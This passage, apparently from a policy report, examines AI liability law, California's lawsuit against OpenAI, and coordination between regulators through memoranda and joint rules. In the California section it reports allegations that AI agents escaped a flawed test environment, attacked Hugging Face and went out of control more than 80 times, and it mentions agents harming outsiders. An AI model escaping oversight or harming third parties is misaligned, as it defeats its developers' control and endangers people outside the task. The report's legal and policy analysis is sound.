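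In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed nearly all the claims to proceed. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's computing power. The judge found this enough to support a claim that Google was liable as a component maker. Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA.

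The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial assistance, which must go beyond routine business services. Garcia pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of its models and to cloud services tailored to Character Technologies' needs. A plaintiff would find knowledge and substantial assistance much harder to show if the app company were an ordinary API customer, because the developer offers much the same service to everyone and may know little about any one product.

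The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. On negligence, she found that the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk and could control it. That reasoning could help a patient sue a developer that knew hospitals were using its model and was the only company able to retrain it.

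In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Garcia's lawyer called the component ruling historic. Google said it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided who was right.

The case settles very little law. At that stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she never found that Google had supplied a component. Her order applied Florida law and doesn't bind other courts. Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that the heartbreaking facts, the novelty of generative AI and the judge's uncertainty about the technology affected the ruling. Google's relationship with Character Technologies was also unusually close, since the founders had worked for Google and the two companies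 had a multibillion-dollar deal. A firm that builds an application for a bank normally has no such ties to the model's developer.

More recent rulings mostly concern companies that run the product themselves. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for false answers in its AI search summaries. Google argued that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. This suggests that a general warning may not protect a company from liability for its model's output. But Google chose to show the summaries to its users, whereas a developer selling API access could argue that its customer made that choice. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for the design of their platforms, which is even less like supplying a model. *When AI Agents Act, Who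 Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that there are essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has tried to settle some of these questions with its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) explains that the Directive treats software, including AI, as a product even when customers use it over the internet. The claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. Software is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, so a court can judge it by what it does without examining its code.

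The Institute gives the example of a hospital that uses an AI system to detect cancer. The system wrongly identifies a patient's tissue as cancer-free, doctors delay treatment, and the patient dies. The system's maker could be liable under the Directive if the system was defective. The hospital's interpretation of the output is a service, so claims against the hospital would fall under national law.

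If the cancer tool used another company's model, the patient's family might be able to sue that company too. According to Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*, the maker of a defective component can be liable if the product's manufacturer controlled its integration and the component made the product defective. A component can be a digital service that the product needs in order to work, which seems to include a model reached through an API. The model's developer has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished tool or from the tool maker's instructions. The two companies would presumably dispute whether the tool maker's prompts or the model's training data caused the defect.

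MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* describes another possible defence, in which developers might argue that a model's output is just information. In *Krone*, the EU's highest court refused to treat bad health advice in a newspaper as a defective product. The European Law Institute would distinguish between displaying information and generating it. A platform that shows a user's recipe for a horseradish poultice, with "eight minutes" mistyped as "eight hours", would be like the newspaper, but if the platform's AI writes the recipe and makes the mistake, the AI may be a defective product. No EU court has yet ruled on this distinction.

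A claimant usually has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier in several situations:

- If the defendant ignores a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, the court also presumes a defect.
- If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it, the court presumes the causal link.
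- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court may presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

The disclosure rule could give a patient's family better access to a developer's tests than the AI Act gives the company that built the tool, although courts can protect trade secrets. A court can also presume a defect when a developer breaches EU safety requirements. This argument seems stronger if the developer skipped the testing required for models with systemic risk than if it published its training summary late.

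The borrower rejected by the loan tool would probably have no claim against the developer under the Directive. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, and the European Law Institute notes that harm from discrimination will often fall outside it. The bank couldn't claim either, because only individuals can. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

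The European Commission had proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for fault-based claims under national law. It would have given claimants access to evidence and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. That might have helped the rejected borrower, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The legal scholar Noto La Diega had argued that these changes were not enough for unpredictable language models, and favoured moving towards strict liability.

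Several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, now want new liability rules. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the summer's incidents with AI agents strengthened their case, since those agents harmed outsiders before anyone had sold a product. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, says the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents. But fines under the Act are paid to the EU and do not compensate victims.

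### California uses a court where it has no licence to withdraw

California doesn't license AI developers, so it cannot suspend a developer's licence. On November 16, 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state's law on frontier AI probably didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in, so Bonta relied on two much older and broader laws. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other allows the state to act against a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares.

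The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that they had escaped. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

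OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesman as saying the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has yet tested either account.

Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every person OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and return money it improperly obtained.

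The orders to change OpenAI's conduct could matter more. A court might require better isolation of test systems or constant monitoring, as a regulator could when granting a licence. But a regulator could have checked the test environment before July. The state has to prove its case after the attack, to a judge who may have no technical staff, and a court order would bind only OpenAI.

The lawsuit also shows how hard it can be to get information without inspection powers. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. The claim that OpenAI misled the public depends partly on the company's safety promises, so other developers may decide to promise less.

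Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June, includes claims for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At least eight other states had already sued the company over harm to ChatGPT users, including harm from dangerous medical advice. These cases could produce rulings on what care a developer owes the public. But OpenAI sells ChatGPT itself, so the rulings may not cover what it owes people harmed by another company's product that uses its models.

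### Contracts that move the loss downstream

A developer can use its contracts with customers to cap its liability to them and to disclaim any promise that the model suits a particular purpose. It can also ask for an indemnity, a promise by the customer to cover the developer's losses if someone sues over the customer's product. *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined* says that technology contracts typically put the risk on customers.

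Suppose the bank pays the application builder $300,000 a year for the loan tool, and the builder pays the developer $40,000 a year for the model. Both contracts cap liability at one year's fees. If the surname fault costs the bank $5 million in compensation, the bank can recover $300,000 from the builder. The builder can recover $40,000 from the developer, which is less than 1% of the bank's loss, even though the developer's training caused the fault.

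These caps usually don't bind an injured patient, who never signed the contracts. The EU's new Directive also prevents companies from using a contract to exclude their liability to her. But if the tool's maker has indemnified the developer, the maker may have to repay whatever the developer owes the patient. Although she is still compensated, the developer then has much less incentive to fix its model. The developer still bears the risk that a small maker can't honour the indemnity.

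Customers with enough influence can get better terms. Since 2023 several developers have promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. Developers could make a similar promise about known bias or medical errors, though it would be harder to price because the risk depends so much on how the customer uses the model. CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* argues that small businesses and citizens now bear most of the risk, and that the companies creating AI systems should bear it instead.

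### Proof, small losses and late payment

Even a patient who can sue the developer may be unable to prove that the model's fault harmed her. Suppose the diagnostic tool misses 10 of every 100 heart attacks in women, and would have missed 6 without the fault. Each of the ten patients can show only a 40% chance that the fault caused her missed diagnosis. Civil courts in the United States generally require her to show that it more likely than not did, so all ten could lose even though the fault harmed four of them. The EU's presumption for complex cases may not help, because the patient still has to show that the fault is likely to have caused the harm.

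The patient might have a stronger case if she ran her own file through the tool again with only the sex changed. This would require the hospital to have kept the file and the developer to still offer the same version of the model. Even if the tool's answer changed, the developer could argue that the doctor should have caught the mistake. The European Law Institute points out that EU countries have their own rules for harm that software causes through a human decision, so the same evidence could succeed in one country and fail in another.

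Small losses may never reach a court. If the surname fault costs 50,000 borrowers $200 each in extra interest, the total is $10 million, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $200. Most borrowers wouldn't know that others had paid less. A class action can combine their claims once somebody has found the pattern. A public authority can sue without waiting for a borrower to complain, although it too would need evidence of the fault.

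Lawsuits are also slow. Nearly two years passed between Sewell Setzer's death and the settlement, long enough for developers to replace their models several times. The threat of a lawsuit can influence a developer earlier, but only if the developer expects to be able to pay the damages. A company can lose no more than its total assets, however much harm it causes.

A post from the Institute for Law & AI suggests awarding punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident reveals a risk of a much larger one. The Hugging Face attack might be an example. The post accepts that some catastrophic risks may produce no smaller accident first, in which case a court could not award these damages until after the catastrophe. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) argues that the law would have to change before AI companies were held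 liable for catastrophic risks.

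## Memoranda of understanding: energy trading and airline cabin crews

Regulators can act sooner than courts, which usually rule on a product after it has hurt somebody. But when several regulators share a problem, they first have to settle who does what. American agencies often do this through a memorandum of understanding, which they can normally sign without a new law. Two long-running examples, from energy trading and airline cabins, show how much these agreements can achieve. In both, at least one agency already had legal power over the trader or airline, so both should have been easier cases than that of a model developer that no sector regulator has power over.

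### Why Congress divides a problem between agencies

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) lists several explanations for why Congress divides a problem among agencies. Congressional committees want the agencies they oversee to get a share of any new power. Members can then take credit for successes and blame another committee's agency for failures. Splitting authority can also be a compromise, because lawmakers who expect one agency to be too strict and another too lenient may refuse to give either sole authority but accept an arrangement that makes the two bargain. Congress may want the expertise of both agencies, or want to make it harder for an industry to win over its regulators. Sometimes nobody planned the division, and it resulted from Congress adding one statute to another over several decades.

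Authority over general-purpose models seems to be divided mostly by accident, since Congress wrote the banking and medical device laws long before such models existed. This is mildly encouraging, because Freeman and Rossi think legislators might actively support coordination when a division is accidental but will probably resist it when the division serves their constituents.

Freeman and Rossi doubt that merging the agencies instead would usually help. Congress seldom agrees to mergers. When it reformed food law in 2011, it largely kept the division of food safety among fifteen federal agencies. After Congress combined more than forty agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, disputes over who investigated drug trafficking continued, and GAO found that they could endanger officers. A merger can move a dispute inside one agency without resolving it. It can also remove a safeguard,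 because a Coast Guard inspection may catch a danger on an oil rig that the drilling regulator missed. A single AI regulator would presumably still need lending experts and medical experts who talked to each other.

So agencies mostly have to coordinate, by consulting each other, signing agreements or writing joint rules. According to a Jotwell review of the article, more binding methods control agencies better but take more of their time. A memorandum takes relatively little time. It can name contacts, divide up work and set terms for exchanging confidential data, but it can't change a statute.

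In June 2012 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, adopted a recommendation based on Freeman and Rossi's research. It urged agencies with overlapping responsibilities to adopt policies for coordinating, and to publish agreements that have broad policy implications. Publication matters because a court usually won't enforce a memorandum, so pressure to keep it has to come from people who know what the agencies promised.

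### The energy regulators agree to share information

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate gas pipelines and some wholesale sales of gas and electricity. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The two markets affect each other, because a company that needs gas next winter will look at the futures price when it negotiates with a supplier.

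In August 2005 Congress gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) new powers to punish manipulation of energy markets. It also gave FERC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) 180 days to sign a memorandum, and they signed it in 65. Under FERC and CFTC's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2005), FERC would send its requests for futures data to the CFTC, which would promptly get the data from the exchange. Each agency would keep the other's information confidential. Their staff could tell each other about current investigations and would try not to ask companies for the same information twice.

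The agreement described each agency's exclusive jurisdiction and acknowledged that some conduct would affect both, but it had no procedure for deciding which agency could punish that conduct. Congress was partly to blame, because it had asked for an agreement only on information requests and confidential data. Still, the agencies could have added more, and they had nearly four months left before their deadline.

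### Amaranth and the two enforcement cases

The omission began to matter within months. Brian Hunter was the head gas trader at Amaranth Advisors, a hedge fund that bet heavily on gas prices. Regulators alleged that in early 2006 he sold large numbers of gas futures on the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) just as the contracts were expiring, to push down their final price. He held other positions that would gain if the price fell.

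A hypothetical example shows how this could be profitable. Each one-cent change in the gas price changes the value of a contract by $100. Suppose a trader sells 3,000 contracts for an average of 5 cents less than they were worth, and the sales push the price down by 10 cents. The trader loses $1.5 million on the sales. If the trader also has bets on 15,000 contracts that gain as the price falls, those bets earn $15 million.

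The CFTC sued Amaranth and Hunter on July 25, 2007. The next day, FERC ordered them to explain why they should not be penalised (*Order to Show Cause and Notice of Proposed Penalties*, 2007). The timing suggests that the agencies were at least talking. In 2009 they announced settlements with Amaranth at the same time, according to the CFTC (2009), but both cases against Hunter continued. In April 2011 FERC fined Hunter $30 million in what its *Order Affirming Initial Decision and Ordering Payment of Civil Penalty* (2011) describes as the first fully litigated case under its new powers.

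Hunter appealed. The CFTC was suing Hunter for the same kind of trading, but it joined the appeal to argue that FERC had no authority to impose the fine, which helped Hunter escape it.

In March 2013 a federal appeals court agreed with Hunter and the CFTC in *Hunter v. FERC*. The Regulatory Review's *Which Federal Agency Can Police Futures Markets?* sets out the court's reasoning. Congress had given the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over futures markets in 1974. Courts are reluctant to find that a later law has implicitly repealed an earlier one, and the 2005 law was at best ambiguous. FERC had a reasonable practical argument, because manipulating futures can change the price of physical gas, but the court held that this effect did not give FERC power over the futures trades.

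Hunter settled with the CFTC in 2014, eight years after the trades. Investment Executive reports a penalty of $750,000 and permanent bans on some kinds of trading. The penalty is 2.5% of FERC's fine, but the two aren't really comparable, because Hunter negotiated the first and FERC imposed the second after a full hearing under a different law. The clearer harm from leaving jurisdiction unsettled was that FERC spent years on a case it had no power to bring.

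Amaranth also exposed a gap that no agreement between these agencies could have closed. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007) found that the fund at times held 100,000 contracts for a single month, equal to about 5% of the gas the United States used in a year. In August 2006 NYMEX told Amaranth to reduce two positions. Amaranth did so but bought equivalent positions on the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), an electronic market that Congress had exempted from most CFTC oversight. NYMEX couldn't routinely see Amaranth's positions there. Within weeks the fund had lost more than $2 billion and collapsed.

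Gas traders understood the exemption. When Amaranth's lead energy trader predicted in an email that the CFTC would ask about a price spike, another trader replied that most of the trades had been swaps on ICE and wrote, "Until they monitor swaps no big deal." Even if FERC and the CFTC had exchanged every document they had, they would not have known Amaranth's full position in time. Congress had to extend the CFTC's powers, which it did in 2008 and 2010.

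A model developer is in some ways like ICE before 2008. The banking regulator sees how the bank uses the model and the health regulator sees how the hospital uses it, but a company that neither of them regulates may hold the information they need. The comparison is imperfect because NYMEX knew which positions it wanted to count, whereas a bank regulator may not know what to ask a developer for.

### What the energy agencies signed in 2014

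In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress required the CFTC and FERC to negotiate again, this time over overlapping jurisdiction as well as information sharing. According to Mondaq's *CFTC and FERC Issue Long Awaited Memoranda of Understanding*, they signed two agreements on January 2, 2014, nearly three years after the deadline. Their earlier agreement to exchange data had taken two months, but neither agency had wanted to give up jurisdiction, and Congress had set no obvious penalty for being late.

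The jurisdiction agreement deals mostly with new products and exemptions. If an electricity market asks FERC to approve a contract that somewhat resembles a futures contract, FERC and CFTC's *Memorandum of Understanding* requires FERC's staff to promptly notify a named contact at the CFTC. The CFTC can say it has no interest, ask for talks, or wait until the application reaches a later stage. If the agencies disagree about how the agreement works, the complaining agency has 15 working days to put its complaint in writing. Staff then have 10 working days to settle the dispute, and directors have another 10. If it is still unresolved, it goes to the commissioners.

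A dispute should therefore reach the commissioners within about seven weeks, which is an improvement on six years of litigation. But the commissioners have no deadline, and nobody can break a tie between the two commissions. The duty to notify covers authorisations and exemptions, so it wouldn't have applied to Hunter's trades. Under its own terms, the agreement does not "expand, alter or limit" either agency's authority. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The CFTC and FERC Agree to Disagree* (2014) noted that the reach of the agencies' enforcement powers was still undecided, and expected FERC to keep pursuing schemes that combined gas or electricity trading with trading in financial contracts.

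The court's ruling left much open to dispute. Akin Gump's *FERC CFTC Memoranda of Understanding Finalized Three Years Late* points out that Hunter had traded only financial gas contracts on organised exchanges. The outcome might differ for a trader who also bought and sold actual gas, or who used the electricity markets that FERC itself regulates.

The information agreement looks more successful. CFTC and FERC's *Memorandum of Understanding* replaced the 2005 text, made each agency's enforcement director the point of contact and provided for periodic review. In an accompanying letter, the two chairs promised to share data on energy markets continuously, so FERC would not have to suspect someone before it asked for data. A FERC surveillance official later called the arrangement "extremely helpful" in Energy Risk's *CFTC accord bolsters Ferc drive to catch manipulation*. The official was not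 a neutral judge, but the claim is plausible, because an analyst who can see both markets is much more likely to notice someone losing money in one to make more in the other.

### Airline cabin crews

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects most American workers from hazards such as loud noise and infected blood. By law, OSHA cannot apply its standards to working conditions over which another federal agency has "exercised" its authority. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) claimed responsibility for the health and safety of aircraft crews. That prevented OSHA from applying its standards to them, but the FAA then wrote few rules of its own. EHS Today's *Congressman Takes Action to Help Airline Crew Safety and Health* quotes Representative Peter DeFazio as saying that the FAA had made "little apparent effort" since.

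A flight attendant who touched a sick passenger's blood might have had less protection than a hospital cleaner in a similar situation, because the FAA didn't use its power to regulate the hazard and the law barred OSHA from regulating it instead.

In August 2000 the agencies signed a memorandum that created a joint team. The team had 120 days to report on whether OSHA's standards could apply in the cabin without endangering the flight (OSHA, 2000), and it reported that December. According to *Flight attendants win major victory for safety* (2001), the team concluded that OSHA's standards on sanitation and on informing workers about hazardous chemicals should apply, along with its rules on records and discrimination. The standards on noise and blood-borne infection could apply in modified form.

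The Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, reviewed the agencies' progress the following year. DOT Office of Inspector General's *Further Delays in Implementing Occupational Safety and Health Standards for Flight Attendants* (2001) found that neither agency had acted on the health problems they had agreed to work on together, and recommended that they set milestones. By April 2002 they had still made no progress, and DOT Office of Inspector General's *Letter to Representative Peter DeFazio on Implementing OSHA Standards for Flight Attendants* (2002) expressed "little confidence" that standards would come soon.

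That pessimism proved justified. *Time-line for Achieving OSHA for Flight Attendants*, published by the flight attendants' union AFA-CWA, describes years of lobbying before Congress intervened. In February 2012 a new law required the two agencies to set milestones for finishing what they had begun in 2000. The FAA published a draft policy that December and received 196 comments, according to its *Occupational Safety and Health Standards for Aircraft Cabin Crewmembers* (2013). It issued the final policy in August 2013. OSHA began enforcing three standards, covering noise, hazardous chemicals and blood-borne infection, on March 26, 2014, according to Galassi's *Applicability of Certain OSHA Standards to Cabin Crew Members on Aircraft* (2014).

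The joint team had listed all of them more than thirteen years earlier. The new policy did not include sanitation, which the team had also thought should apply.

The agencies signed a new memorandum in August 2014, after enforcement had begun. Under FAA and OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards for Aircraft Cabin Crewmembers* (2014), OSHA first investigates a complaint by phone and fax, and does not expect to need to inspect aircraft in operation. This approach is sensible for checking whether an airline trains its staff to handle chemicals, but it may be less reliable for measuring cabin noise. Each agency appointed a liaison, and the agencies agreed to meet twice a year for two years, then as necessary. Either agency can end the agreement with 60 days' notice.

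In early 2026, OSHA's website still listed only those three standards for cabin crews, besides duties such as record-keeping that had always applied. For other hazards, such as excessive heat or poor sanitation, crews depend on whatever the FAA chooses to do. Pilots did not benefit. Their union had asked the FAA to address fatigue, cosmic radiation, laser strikes, contaminated oxygen masks and other hazards, but the FAA replied that pilots' safety was outside the scope of the policy.

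OSHA gained something in practice because Congress had already given it general authority over workplaces in 1970. The FAA's claim had displaced that authority. Once the FAA declared that it had not exercised its own authority over three kinds of hazard, the displacement ended for those three. The FAA could not have given OSHA, by agreement, power that Congress had never granted.

An AI law could repeat the mistake of 1975 if it kept sector regulators out wherever a central AI regulator claimed responsibility. The bank's regulator might then have to leave the surname fault to a central regulator that had no rule on lending and no plan to write one. A safer law would keep the sector regulator out only when the central regulator had a rule in force for that particular hazard.

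### Which agreements work

GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2023) sets out eight leading practices for cooperation between agencies, including defining a common goal, making somebody accountable for reaching it and keeping written agreements up to date. These are sensible, but part of the evidence for such advice comes from groups already known to be doing well. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014) describes one GAO study that examined four well-regarded groups, including one set up under a memorandum between the Defense and Education departments. Unless failed groups are examined too, it is hard to know whether they followed the same practices. Energy trading and cabin safety are useful cases because both include agreements that failed.

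Deadlines had a large but unreliable effect. The cabin safety team finished its report in about four months because the agreement set a due date. The agencies had no deadline for acting on the report, and they didn't act on it. After Congress demanded milestones in 2012, OSHA was enforcing standards within about two years. But FERC and the CFTC missed a deadline that Congress had set. Deadlines seem to work best for a specific piece of work that someone outside the agencies will check, and worst when meeting them means giving up jurisdiction.

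All the energy agreements named a contact, which is useful, but none made one person responsible for settling who could punish a trader like Hunter. In the cabin case, the official who pressed hardest was the inspector general, who could embarrass the FAA but not write its rules. For a fault in a general-purpose model, an agreement would need to specify which regulator must find out whether the same fault is affecting other industries, and set a deadline for doing so.

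Memoranda are probably most useful for sharing data, because sharing takes few of an agency's resources and needs no change in its powers. Routine sharing works better than sharing on request, because a regulator that has to ask must already suspect something. Confidentiality can limit the benefit, though. FERC generally needs the CFTC's written consent to pass on the data it receives, so a company harmed by manipulation might never see the evidence. A hospital could be in the same position if a bank regulator shared a report on the model the hospital uses.

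Regular review lets agencies correct an agreement that isn't working, but they can also meet twice a year without changing anything. The 2014 cabin agreement requires the agencies to go through a process like the one in 2013, including public comment, before OSHA can cover another hazard. That protects airlines from sudden changes but also makes it easy to leave the list of hazards as it is.

### Testing an AI agreement

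The memorandum on AI that Britain and the United States signed in April 2024 meets some of these criteria. Under it, their AI safety institutes would work together on testing advanced models, with a definite first task of at least one joint test on a publicly available model. By the end of that year the institutes had published joint pre-release tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which was more than the FAA and OSHA achieved in the eleven years after their joint report.

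They could do this because both developers agreed to take part. Neither institute had the power to demand access to an unreleased model. If the developers had refused, the institutes could still have pooled their staff and methods, but they could have tested only what any customer could buy. If they had found a serious fault, they could have reported it to the developer but not ordered a repair. The January 2026 memorandum between British and EU financial regulators has a stronger basis because both sides already have powers over the suppliers they have designated.

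A similar agreement could help regulators deal with the model that sometimes drops the word "not". The banking and health regulators could agree to send each other a monthly list of faults found in AI products, with the name of the underlying model. An official at one of them would compare the lists and have 30 days to report any match. This would cost little, and within a couple of months it could reveal that misstated credit histories and misstated allergies had a common cause, which the regulators might otherwise never discover.

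They would then have to ask the developer to fix it. The banking agencies may be able to examine the developer under the Bank Service Company Act. If so, the agreement would help them use that power and share some of the results. If not, the developer could decline to answer either regulator.

The regulators could still put pressure on the developer through its customers. The health regulator could refuse to clear new devices built on the model until their makers showed that the fault was under control, and the banking regulator could tell banks to stop using it for loan decisions. A developer that could ignore one community bank might not ignore every bank and device maker at once. But each regulator would have to justify its order under its own law, with evidence about its own industry, and patients and borrowers would lose any benefit from the products in the meantime. The pressure would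 work only if those customers mattered enough to the developer, which is doubtful when banks and hospitals are a small part of its business.

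## Joint rulemaking: car emissions and derivatives

A memorandum of understanding binds only the agencies that sign it. If two agencies want to bind companies, they can jointly write a rule that the companies must obey and can challenge in court. American agencies seldom do this. Freeman and Rossi cite National Archives figures showing that 139 of the 3,572 federal rules issued in 2010, or 3.9%, were joint rules.

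### How two agencies make one rule

When agencies write a rule together, each needs a statute that already lets it regulate the matter, and each has to publish a proposal, take public comments and explain its final decision. They can share most of this work by writing one preamble (the explanation that comes before the legal text) and relying on one body of analysis. They can also agree on common definitions.

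Each agency still makes its own final decision. An agency with a single head needs that person's signature, and a commission has to vote. If either agency refuses, there is no joint rule. A joint rule may be a single text with several signature pages, or nearly identical texts that each agency puts in its own part of the federal code. Freeman and Rossi call the second kind a "common" rule.

A court can strike down one agency's half of a joint rule and leave the other in place. It generally asks whether the second agency would have wanted its half to stand alone, and whether that half can work without the first. A limit on fuel use works without a limit on carbon dioxide. A shared definition is harder to split, because its purpose is to show companies which agency regulates them.

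Agencies often make joint rules without an order from Congress, but they need some shared legal ground. Between 1997 and 2012, every pair of agencies that made a joint rule had a major law in common. Pairs were most likely to make joint rules when their political leanings were close to each other's and far from the president's. About 30% of such pairs made at least one joint rule in a presidential term, compared with about a quarter of all pairs. They may have hoped that the White House would find it harder to reject a policy backed by two sets of experts. The White House's review office asked for changes to joint rules about 13.5 percentage points less often than to other rules. These figures probably include some rules that Congress required, so they are only a rough guide to what agencies do by choice.

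### One fleet of cars under two laws

The best-known joint rule, on car emissions, had the president's full support. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets fuel economy standards, the average miles per gallon that a carmaker's fleet must meet. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates air pollution, and by 2009 it was preparing to limit greenhouse gases from cars. Burning a gallon of gasoline always produces about the same amount of carbon dioxide, so the two agencies were about to regulate nearly the same thing in different units. California also had its own greenhouse gas standards, which 13 other states had adopted, so carmakers could have faced three sets of rules.

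President Obama announced a single national programme in May 2009, and the agencies finished the rule for model years 2012 to 2016 on April 1, 2010. DieselNet's *US EPA, DOT adopt fuel economy and GHG standards for light-duty vehicles* (2010) reports that the agencies received more than 130,000 comments and expected new cars in 2016 to average 250 grams of carbon dioxide per mile and 34.1 miles per gallon.

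Those two targets don't quite match. Burning a gallon of gasoline releases about 8,887 grams of carbon dioxide, so 250 grams per mile corresponds to 35.5 miles per gallon, and 34.1 miles per gallon corresponds to 261 grams. Air conditioning accounts for most of the 11-gram difference. EPA could give carmakers credit for air conditioners that leaked less or used less energy, but the law NHTSA works under made that difficult. The agencies therefore set a slightly easier fuel economy target, so that the same fleet could meet both.

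Testing was less of a problem than it might have been. Since 1975 the fuel economy law had required NHTSA to use EPA's test procedures. EPA runs a car on rollers in a laboratory and measures the carbon in its exhaust, which gives both the fuel economy and the carbon dioxide figure. The agencies had to reconcile several other differences between their laws, which Freeman and Rossi describe:

| Question | NHTSA's law | EPA's law | Solution |
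|---|---|---|---|
| Can a carmaker choose to pay fines instead of complying? | Yes | No | Temporary, easier EPA limits for makers with small sales |
| How long do credits for beating a target last? | Five years forward, three years back | No fixed limit | EPA adopted NHTSA's limits |
| How far ahead can the standards run? | Five years at a time | No fixed limit | Both covered five model years |

The agencies also used different computer models to estimate what cleaner technology would cost, and their staff met often, sometimes daily, to agree on the assumptions. The agencies disagreed about safety too. NHTSA had relied on a study suggesting that stricter standards would lead to smaller and more dangerous cars, while EPA preferred another study. They eventually agreed that the danger was probably smaller than NHTSA's study implied. They still produced separate estimates of costs and benefits,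 which GAO noted were consistent but not directly comparable.

The White House and California made the deal possible. *U.S. Light-Duty Vehicle GHG and CAFE Standards Final Rule Summary* (2010), by the clean-transport research group ICCT, calls it a "groundbreaking agreement" between the federal government, California and the carmakers. California agreed to accept cars that met the federal standards, and the major carmakers promised not to sue. The carmakers had good reason to settle, because the alternative was a separate standard in 14 states, and General Motors and Chrysler depended on federal money to survive. Few pairs of agencies can expect such favourable conditions. Freeman worked on climate policy in the White House at the time, so the article's favourable view of the process isn't entirely neutral, though it relies on public documents.

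The agencies projected that the rule would save 1.8 billion barrels of oil and prevent about 960 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions over the lifetime of the cars it covered. They expected the buyer of a 2016 car to pay roughly $950 more but come out about $3,000 ahead through lower fuel bills. These savings came from the strictness of the standards, and two separate, equally strict rules might have saved as much fuel. Issuing the rule jointly made compliance simpler and cheaper, but there seems to be no good estimate of by how much.

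Some industry groups sued over EPA's half of the joint rule, arguing among other things that it added little to NHTSA's. In 2012 a federal appeals court upheld EPA's standards because EPA had its own legal duty to regulate, whatever NHTSA did.

### How the car standards came apart

EPA and NHTSA made a second joint rule in 2012, for model years 2017 and later. According to the Department of Transportation, the president had requested it. EPA set standards up to 2025, but NHTSA could bind carmakers only up to 2021 because of its five-year limit. In 2020, under President Trump, the agencies replaced these standards with weaker ones for 2021 to 2026. IEA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Final Rule* records that they did this jointly too. Joint rulemaking had kept the two standards close together but had done little to keep them strict.

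Under President Biden the agencies returned to separate rules. The AASHTO Journal reported that NHTSA said it had worked closely with EPA to keep compliance costs down. EPA finished its standards for 2027 to 2032 in March 2024, and NHTSA finished its standards for 2027 to 2031 that June, according to a timeline from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. Agencies that already work well together may not need a joint rule, especially if one of them is ready sooner.

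Since then the federal government has dismantled most of the system. In July 2025 Congress reduced the fines for missing fuel economy standards to zero. In February 2026 EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health, and repealed every greenhouse gas standard for cars and trucks. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) concludes that the Clean Air Act never authorised the agency to set such standards in response to global climate change.

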